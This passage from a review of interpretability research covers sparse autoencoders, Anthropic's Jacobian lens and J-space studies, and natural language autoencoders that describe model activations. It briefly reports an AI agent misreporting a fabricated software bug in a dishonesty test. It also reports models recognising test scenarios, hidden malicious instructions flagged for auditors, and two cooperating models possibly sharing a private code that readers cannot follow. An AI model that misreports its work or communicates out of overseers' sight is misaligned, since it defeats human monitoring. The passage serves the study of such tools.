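Features that recur across models would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the dictionaries of many models had an entry for costly precautions, it would be harder to dismiss that entry as an accident of one SAE. Meng and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues (2025) that found correspondences between the SAE feature spaces of different language models, and their own results suggest the same.

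They ran a small model and Gemma 3 27B on the same text and fitted a linear map between their activations. They used the map to translate the small model's SAE directions into the larger model's, and the existing verbaliser then named them. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the names agreed with the reference labels in 32.8 per cent of ordinary test cases, compared with 37.6 per cent for a verbaliser trained on that model's own entries. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the figures were 18.2 and 17.6 per cent. A verbaliser trained on one model can therefore interpret another model's directions about as well as one trained on that other model, although neither does very well on the smaller models.

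This suggests that the models arrange at least some of their concepts in similar ways. But all three belong to the Gemma 3 family and share a tokenizer, which makes such similarity more likely. The experiment also didn't test whether the large model's dictionary had its own entry for each translated direction.

Comparing layer 5 of one model with layer 5 of another could also miss a concept that both have, because differences in design can change the layers where it appears. In Gemma 2, Liu and Deng found that entries tied to particular output tokens were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, these entries were almost absent in the early layers and became more common with depth, while entries tied to input tokens showed the opposite pattern. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to whether a model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them.

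A fair comparison between models also needs a baseline from repeated runs on one model. Suppose 30 per cent of entries recur when a researcher trains two dictionaries on the same model, and 20 per cent recur between dictionaries trained on different models. The 80 per cent that do not recur between models cannot all be attributed to differences in the models' concepts, because 70 per cent do not recur even when the model is the same.

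### The holist objection

Matching a summary's concepts to dictionary features assumes that a concept can correspond to a single labelled feature, or perhaps a few. Holists about meaning think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Grindrod argues that language models fit this view, since they place words near others with similar meanings, and that sparse autoencoders do not refute it.

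The rival view is that a word's meaning is built from features. "King", for example, might combine entries for masculine, royal and leader. SAEs seem to support this view because they rebuild activations by adding up entries. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable, and a small stock of them could rebuild many words. Yet the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. Similarly, an SAE's success at rebuilding activations doesn't by itself show that its entries are units of meaning.

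Grindrod also looks at the entries active on "growing" in an early sentence of *Moby-Dick* and finds that only four contribute noticeably. By far the strongest responds to forms of "grow", and the others respond to "-ing" endings, first-person passages and verbs involving the body. Most of the meaning is in one entry that is nearly as specific as the word itself. On this view, entries and words belong to the same network of similarities, and entries are not more basic than words.

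If that is right, a one-to-one match between a claim and a label misses what gives the entry its meaning. Comparing relations would be better, for example whether the model places the bridge closure nearer to a drug recall than to the opening of a new bridge. The similarity measures used alongside probes do this, but shared topics and wording cause problems for them.

The objection rests partly on a hand-picked example from a single-layer model. Much of the remaining evidence consists of automatic labels, which may make entries look odder than they are. Grindrod also accepts that steering sometimes shows that entries play a causal role. A model could use one direction for costly precautions even if that direction's meaning depended on its place among thousands of others.

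A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. The model might represent a precaution that causes a loss through a pattern of entries for official action, danger, loss and cause, none of which has the right label. The concept would then count as missing in the match rate. To find it, a researcher could look for one fixed weighting of the entries that distinguishes bridge closures, drug recalls and grounded aircraft from stories in which the loss came before the precaution.

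## Which internal representations can a model put into words?

A sparse autoencoder learns the entries that best rebuild an activation, and many of them represent things no summary would mention. Another way to look for a summary's concepts is to work backwards from the model's output to the directions that lead it to say particular words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They conclude that a model uses a small part of each activation both to report what it is representing and to reason without writing anything down. If they are right, that part is the best place to look for a match with a summary.

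### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one activation while a model reads a text. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and later ones. Because the change is small, its effect is roughly proportional to its size, and the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes how the final activations respond. The model multiplies a final activation by another matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token, so multiplying W_U by the Jacobian gives the approximate effect on each token's score.

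A Jacobian from a single text mixes what a direction generally means with how the model uses it in that text. For example, adding a direction that represents closures makes the word "closed" slightly more likely at some later point in most texts, but it makes "no" much more likely in a text that ends "Is the bridge open, yes or no?" If, across 100 texts, it raises the score of "closed" by 1 in 60 of them and the score of "no" by 5 in just one, the average increases are 0.6 and 0.05. Averaging over many texts therefore keeps the word that the direction usually makes more likely and removes most of what depends on one text.

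Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts that resembled the models' training text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}]

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, h_{final,t′} is the final activation at the same position or a later one, and E is the average over prompts and positions. To read an activation, they replace all the later layers with this single matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

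The norm step rescales the activation as the model does before it picks a token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. This method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later.

Two older methods also turn activations into lists of tokens. The logit lens applies W_U directly to activations from earlier layers, as if every layer used the same directions for the same words. The tuned lens trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer early instead of the intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way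 through the model, and the logit lens gave meaningless fragments until the later layers. The J-lens recovered known intermediate concepts better than either method on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried.

### Splitting an activation in two

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, and no negative weights:

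h = Σ_w c_w v_w + r, with every c_w ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

Here v_w is the J-lens vector for token w, c_w is its weight, and r is the remainder. A search algorithm picks the vectors and weights that leave the smallest remainder it can find. The J-space is the set of all points that weighted sums of these vectors can reach, usually with k no higher than 25. The sum chosen for an activation is its J-space part.

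For example, with three J-lens vectors in a plane and k = 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin, and nearly every point in the plane lies outside it. In a real model, the J-space is likewise a collection of narrow wedges, and it shares its neurons with the model's other representations.

The vectors also allow precise interventions. If an activation contains 3 units of the "soccer" vector and 0.5 units of the "rugby" vector, a swap produces 0.5 units of "soccer" and 3 units of "rugby" and does not change the rest of the activation.

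### What the model reports

In the simplest test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens. When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, the model said it had thought of rugby.

This success is unsurprising, since the lens selects directions for their effect on words. It is less clear whether the rest of the model's representation of rugby would have worked just as well. To find out, the researchers needed a representation that did not come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Then they split the result into a J-space part, with k = 16, and a remainder.

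The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance, which is about a quarter of the vector's length because variance depends on squared length. The researchers repeated the swaps with all the changes rescaled to the same size. The target was among the model's five most probable answers on 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space parts, 5 per cent when they swapped the remainders, and 88 per cent when they swapped pure J-lens vectors.

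Even the 5 per cent seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers could detect rugby from the remainder and then write it into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this route by clamping the relevant J-space coordinates (holding them at their original values throughout the run), the remainder had no effect.

In another test, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model read the question, the model reported lightning at the right point in its answer and didn't write the word earlier. So a J-lens vector can make a word available without forcing the model to say it at once. Here too, the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the pure J-lens vector. The rest of the concept vector produced few reports, even when it was several times stronger.

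### Reasoning with words it never writes

A model could use one set of representations to talk about a text and another to work things out from it, in which case its summaries would reveal little about the second set. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions, in which the model has to work out an unstated fact before it can answer. One was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the model's representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

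Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. If the spider vector contained a trace of "8" and the concept swap were just inserting a new answer, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers then repeated the split on 90 two-hop questions. They built a representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it through different clues. The J-space part usually accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

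| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-hop questions: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder matters more for reasoning than for naming. Clamping reduced its effect from 28 to 6 per cent, so the remainder probably works mostly by changing the J-space at later layers. Clamping also keeps the original concept in the J-space while the remainder represents a different one, so the 6 per cent shows that the J-space usually determines the result when the two conflict.

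Other swaps tested the strongest of the four claims about the bridge summary, that several tasks draw on the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But of 192 such swaps, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, and none of the swaps between numbers did.

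Most failures occurred when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the J-lens. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The concept of a costly precaution could easily be more like the numbers than like France, because no common word names it.

#### Changing behaviour by training reports

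If a model uses the same representations for reports and silent reasoning, training it to give different reports should also change what it does when nobody asks for a report. Gurnee and colleagues took about 10,000 partly finished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained the model only on the answer. They then tested it without the question.

In one test, the model had to report progress on a task in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug. Training lowered its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such vectors raised it to 0.23, so part of the change must have another cause.

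Training a model to write a certain kind of summary might also create the internal concepts that those summaries mention. The summaries would then match the model's internals, but perhaps because of the training rather than because the concepts are natural.

### What the model uses without putting it into words

The J-space does not contain everything the model represents about a text, and the model doesn't always use what the J-space contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named their own language, and replaced that language with another in the J-space while the model processed the question. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted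 French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates whichever task the model was doing. So a concept in the J-space may play no part in the current task, such as writing a summary, even though it can influence other answers.

Given a passage with lines of roughly equal length, the model broke its own lines at about the right column, but hardly any numbers appeared in the J-lens. Changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the change moved the answer from "F" to "S".

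The information was available to the model in every case, but it entered the J-space only when the question required it. This also happened with grammar. When the next word should be an adjective, the model correctly supplied one, but "adjective" was among the top J-lens tokens only when the researchers asked about the part of speech instead. Similarly, a request for a summary could bring a concept into the J-space that would be absent if the model read the same passage for another purpose.

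A concept can also enter the J-space just because the prompt mentions it. In tests where the model copied an unrelated sentence, naming a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. So for the bridge passage, finding "safety" in the J-space would be more informative than finding "closed" or "trade", which the passage contains.

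A word in the J-space also doesn't have to describe the text correctly. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. The instruction hardly moved a probe for Python code from which they had removed the J-space part, though real Python code did. Conversely, past-tense sentences strongly activated a similar probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. The words the model is ready to produce about a text can therefore differ from how it represents the text outside the J-space.

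### About 25 words, but fewer ideas

The J-space has readable content only from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Before that range, the J-lens mostly gives noise. After it, the J-lens lists the next word the model will write, so finding a summary's words there is almost no evidence of what the model took from the source.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a median of about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time in the middle layers. They counted the vectors by adding them one by one until another improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Together, the active vectors never explained more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

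Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were in the J-space at any point across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the J-space after it had read the first few, including ones it had not read yet. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents the category through the words that belong to it. When the list moved on to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

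This is the closest the study comes to showing a generalisation from several cases. It suggests that a concept with no name could show up as a cluster of words, perhaps "closure", "recall" and "grounded" for a costly precaution. But a cluster can also reflect simple association. After the single word "shark", the J-lens output already included "whale", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to check that the cluster appears for costly precautions on different topics, but not for a bridge that closes because nobody uses it.

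#### Which dictionary features lie in the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with SAE features. They passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and used excess kurtosis to measure how sharply the resulting scores peaked on a few tokens. For example, the scores for a feature representing numerical limits peaked very sharply on "limit" and its variants. The feature was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to output "limit".

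After the researchers excluded features that mainly predict the next token, those with a sharp peak made up at most about 15 per cent of the dictionary. The rest were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, which a good summary would leave out. However, a feature for a concept that takes several words to express could also have flat scores, so not everything outside the J-space is bookkeeping.

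The J-lens can also correct misleading labels. One feature was most active on technical and scientific prose, which would suggest a label such as "technical exposition". Its top tokens in the J-lens were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed the feature in an artificial test scenario, the model said the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

### Summaries suffer when the J-space is removed

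To test which tasks require the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words, so that the removal would not simply delete the word the model was about to write. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks with narrower and wider bands.

Even with the widest band, performance barely changed on judging sentiment and grammaticality, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage. It fell sharply on summarisation, translation, analogies, trivia recall, two-hop questions and sonnet writing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that summarisation fell below the level of a much smaller model whose J-space was intact.

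This is direct evidence that summarising depends on the J-space, but the result might be due to the length of summaries rather than to gist. Most of the tasks on which performance held up need only a short answer, while a summary gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. If the removal spoiled one token in twenty, a one-token answer would be unaffected 95 per cent of the time, but a 60-token summary would contain at least one spoiled token about 95 per cent of the time.

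But length cannot be the whole explanation, because trivia questions and analogies also have short answers, and the model did much worse on them. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though the working made the output longer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps means the model doesn't need to hold them in the J-space.

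Removing the J-space while the model read ordinary documents changed its predictions much less than it did on the two-hop questions. Where predictions did change, it was often because the model had lost the kind of general description of a passage that a good summary needs. It still wrote plausible text, but its predictions no longer reflected, for example, the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

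The experiment removed whatever was most active at each position, so it doesn't show which concepts a summary needs. It also gave summarisation a single score, which doesn't separate copied phrases from inferred ideas. A model that can still extract answers without its J-space might also still copy phrases from the bridge passage into a summary, and lose only what it has to infer, such as the idea that the precaution itself did harm.

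### Is the result true by construction?

The J-lens selects directions for their average effect on output words, so finding that these directions change the words the model reports mainly confirms that the method works. The comparison with the remainder has a similar bias, because the remainder is what is left after removing the directions that are best at producing words.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts and published. In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long extend this objection to another of the study's findings. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the model's MLP layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and that some attention heads specialise in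 copying J-lens vectors to later positions. They took this as a sign that the model broadcasts the contents of the J-space to many of its parts. Butlin and colleagues reply that a method based on effects on the output should be expected to find influential vectors, even if each one influences the output in a different way.

The reasoning results are harder to explain this way. The spider vector is defined by its effect on the word "spider", and that doesn't guarantee that swapping it would change the model's answer from 8 to 6. The Spanish passages are even stronger evidence against this explanation. If J-lens vectors just pushed the model strongly towards certain words, swapping "Spanish" for "French" should have disrupted the model's Spanish, but it affected only answers that required the model to identify the language.

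Like the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens assign a direction to every word. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. A direction is therefore not necessarily important for reasoning just because it is tied to a word.

The J-lens's averaging has a less obvious limitation. A model might be able to describe a representation in one context but not in most others, and the average would then largely erase it. This could be true of the paired SAE entries that had no fixed meaning and seemed to follow the main ideas of whatever passage the model was reading. The J-lens is therefore good evidence about concepts that mean the same thing everywhere, but weaker evidence that a summary can't express anything else.

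### Concepts with no single token

The J-lens has one vector per token, but most of the content of a summary takes several tokens to express. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as the fragment "phot". A phrase such as "costly precaution" can appear only as separate words that a reader has to combine.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions, one of which, the template lens, finds directions for whole words. They had Claude write passages that led up to each of about 12,700 common words and stopped just before it. The average activation at the end of a word's passages, after some statistical adjustment, gave the direction for that word. On a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. But because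 the template lens is built from activations just before the model says a word, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

The oracle lens trains a model to propose short phrases whose template directions, added together, rebuild as much of an activation as possible. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31 per cent of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the different directions. Natural language autoencoders, which rebuild activations from free text, explain more of the variance, but the researchers suspect that the oracle lens is less likely to invent content.

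At most positions, the phrases predicted upcoming text, but at boundaries such as full stops and line breaks, they often described the situation instead. When the model read faulty code, the phrase "delete keys while iterating" identified the bug, even though the model's own continuations from that point contained only ordinary code. This looks more like a summary than anything the J-lens produces, and it suggests that boundaries are good places to look for summaries.

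A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, so the J-lens would leave out the causal claim in the bridge summary, just as a pooled list of dictionary entries would. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise the contents of its J-space in ways the J-lens misses.

#### Do the early layers contain more?

The J-lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the model. Concepts the model can put into words may take several layers to form. Or the lens may miss them in early layers, because a single average matrix may be a poor approximation of so many later layers.

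One experiment tested this partly without the J-lens. The researchers blended the input representations of two countries in varying proportions and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, where the J-lens becomes readable, the activation stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The change at that depth is therefore not an artefact of the lens. The early layers could still contain concepts that a better method could read.

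### Outside commentary and replication

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when a limited workspace makes it available to many specialised systems. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The commentaries discuss that question at length, but they are also relevant to what the J-space is.

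Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They thought 25 concepts seemed high compared with the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, and suspected that many of the vectors describe the same thing. The experiments with word lists support their view. They also asked for tests of whether concepts compete for space. When the model had to hold a concept in mind and solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence, the concept and the answer rarely appeared at the same token. The answer reached the top of the J-lens list on 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model only had to do the arithmetic.

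In another test, from research on conscious control, the model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the J-space's range of layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. So a model can correctly name a concept without depending on that concept's J-lens vector at every layer, and a researcher who intervened only in those earlier layers could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the vector.

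Butlin and colleagues separate three possible conclusions. The weakest is that the model can report some of its representations and reason with them, and they find strong support for this. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, in which each affects what enters next and all reach the rest of the model through shared mechanisms. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules that all receive the same information.

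A concept available when the model summarises would be more likely to be available in its other tasks if the model had a unified stream rather than a collection, though the model still might not use it.

They also doubt that the J-space has quite the right boundaries. Tokens such as "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each get a vector, though the model may have one concept for all of them, while "sheepdog" may have no vector. If the model has a true workspace, the J-space probably overlaps with only part of it. This is consistent with the study's finding that, in the early part of the J-space's range, the SAE features best aligned with the J-space were amplified even more strongly than the J-lens vectors.

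Nearly all of these experiments used Claude models, whose activations outside researchers cannot inspect. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the *External commentary*. Anthropic released code for the main methods and an online demo that applies the J-lens to open models. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-space in a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They do not know whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one, or none.

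## How much of an activation can a text carry?

A model summarising the bridge passage hasn't been trained to preserve its activations in the words it writes, but researchers can train a model to do this. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation in English and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their results give some idea of what to expect from an ordinary summary.

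### Two models and one description

The first model, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets. The second model, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the same model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It estimates the activation from the snippets, without access to the original text. The model under study doesn't change.

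Training reduces the average squared distance between the activation h and the guess ĥ(z), where z is the description:

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement learning instead, in which a model tries several outputs and becomes more likely to produce the ones that receive a higher reward. In the open-model versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of one activation, and those that help the reconstructor guess the activation more closely become more probable.

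This loss does not reward readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text that stops at a random point and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the stopping point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable text.

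### Sixty to eighty per cent of the variance

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would explain 0 per cent of the variance, and a perfect one would explain 100 per cent. After the training on summaries, reconstructors typically explained 30 to 40 per cent. After reinforcement learning, the Claude NLAs reached 60 to 80 per cent. Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 followed similar curves, and Opus 4.6 stayed below them throughout. The open model Gemma-3-27B rose from 38 to 71 per cent. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on three smaller open models and reached about 75 per cent.

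These figures are far higher than those for the J-space part of an activation, which explained a tenth or less. This is partly because the reconstructor does more than add up the directions for the words it reads. For example, if a description mentions a local news report that has just finished a sentence, the reconstructor can fill in the punctuation, tense and style that usually go with such a report.

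Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much of an activation such local cues can explain. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, explained 64 per cent of the variance in activations from Qwen3-8B. An NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive positions explained about 80 per cent. Explaining 70 per cent of the variance therefore does not mean capturing 70 per cent of what the model has understood.

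### Reading the activation or guessing the text?

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that the verbaliser does more than recognise a few nearby words and guess the rest of the passage, even though nearby words predict so much of an activation. The study used models that had been separately trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each base model had three versions, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". At positions where the text was identical for all three, the descriptions named the right word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another version's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

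Descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's first language. For almost every wording of the questions, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may have added some inferences of its own, but the result still suggests that a model's written answer can leave out information available in its activations.

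What a description mentions depends heavily on the position of the activation. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts, and had a judge check whether each mentioned the threat an auditor was looking for. In three of the collections, at most 30 per cent of the descriptions did. When a document contained a hidden malicious instruction, descriptions from tokens inside the instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to mention the threat as those from tokens outside it.

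Since each description takes about 130 tokens to write, they also tested ways of choosing in advance which positions to describe. A ranking based on who wrote each token and where it appeared in the chat usually did better than signals from the model's computation. In three collections, describing the top 5 per cent of positions found the threat at least 95.8 per cent as often as describing all of them. In the fourth, the figure was 81 per cent. The judge checked only whether a description was relevant. But a researcher who read the description of one position in the bridge passage and found no mention of lost trade would have learned little about the other positions.

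### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers, such as classifying the text an activation came from. Scores on all five rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. That NLA explained the least variance of the three but had the best scores on four of the five tests, so variance explained is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

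Lek and colleagues gave a judge only the description and a question about the source. Across the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, the judge picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A harder test used pairs of nearly identical sources, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how many times more probable the judge found the correct answer when given the right description instead of the description of the other source. In the NLAs they trained themselves, this ratio was typically about 2 to 3 at the start of reinforcement learning and about 3 to 11 after a few hundred updates. The descriptions had evidently begun to include details beyond the topic.

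Bazzani and Mossing found that every skill they tested improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstructions kept getting more accurate. They suggest that training may replace information that has little effect on the reconstruction with information that has more.

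Some descriptions also identify content that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though this worked only about half the time and some of the lines were garbled.

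### Could the two models share a private code?

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could start using words in ways that no reader would recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their snippets. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. If the reconstructor had depended on exact wording or order, the drop would have been much larger.

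A code based on meaning could survive all three. In the researchers' example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might falsely name one of its kings. If the verbaliser often did this, the reconstructor could learn that a named king indicates a text about the dynasty, whether or not the text mentions him. A French translation of the description would still name the king, so it would preserve the code.

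*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the score of the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser to that of an independent reconstructor. This is a better test, because a code specific to the original pair would raise only the first score. But if the independent reconstructor was also trained on texts with the false references to kings, it could use them too.

### Why a false claim can help the reconstruction

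A false detail can help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation included several names, such as "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Both are wrong, but they look enough like "Grizzell" that they may have brought the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

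This would also explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a substantial drop in variance explained when they rewrote descriptions to remove contradictory claims. At least one claim in a contradictory pair must be false, but the pair can still narrow down the activation.

A false claim can also survive because it barely affects the reconstruction error. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment with fluent rival descriptions that each made one claim false. Given an original description and 40 activations, a stand-in for the reconstructor picked the right activation 95 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by chance. But a false rival increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, while the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

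The difference is so small because the reconstruction already has an error, and the edit moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to that error. If a reconstruction is 10 units from its target and an edit moves it 1 unit at right angles to the error, the new distance is √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. The edit therefore barely lowers the verbaliser's reward, even though it moves the reconstruction noticeably.

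True and informative text can go unrewarded too. Lek and colleagues prove that once the reconstructor has read a description z, its lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four directions is zero, so the expected error is 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of left and right is also zero. The error is still 2, and the verbaliser gets no credit for having halved the possibilities.

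### How many of the claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that Opus 4.6's NLA made about the source text. Haiku judged a substantial share of them false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were true more often than those that appeared once.

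Lek and colleagues reported much worse figures. The source did not support, or directly contradicted, 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the four released NLAs and 78 to 84 per cent in their own three NLAs. Both this rate and the number of writing defects rose during training. An index combining the two correlated with variance explained at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model.

The two studies used different models and judges, and may also have counted different claims. An NLA often predicts what comes next in the text, and the text so far may neither confirm nor rule out the prediction. Lek and colleagues would count such a prediction as unsupported, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked only at claims their judge could verify. The higher figures therefore shouldn't be read as the share of false claims. Neither study found that ordinary NLA training makes the descriptions more truthful.

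The false claims in NLA descriptions are still usually related to the source, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to read descriptions for repeated themes and check anything important by another method. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

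### Identifying without explaining

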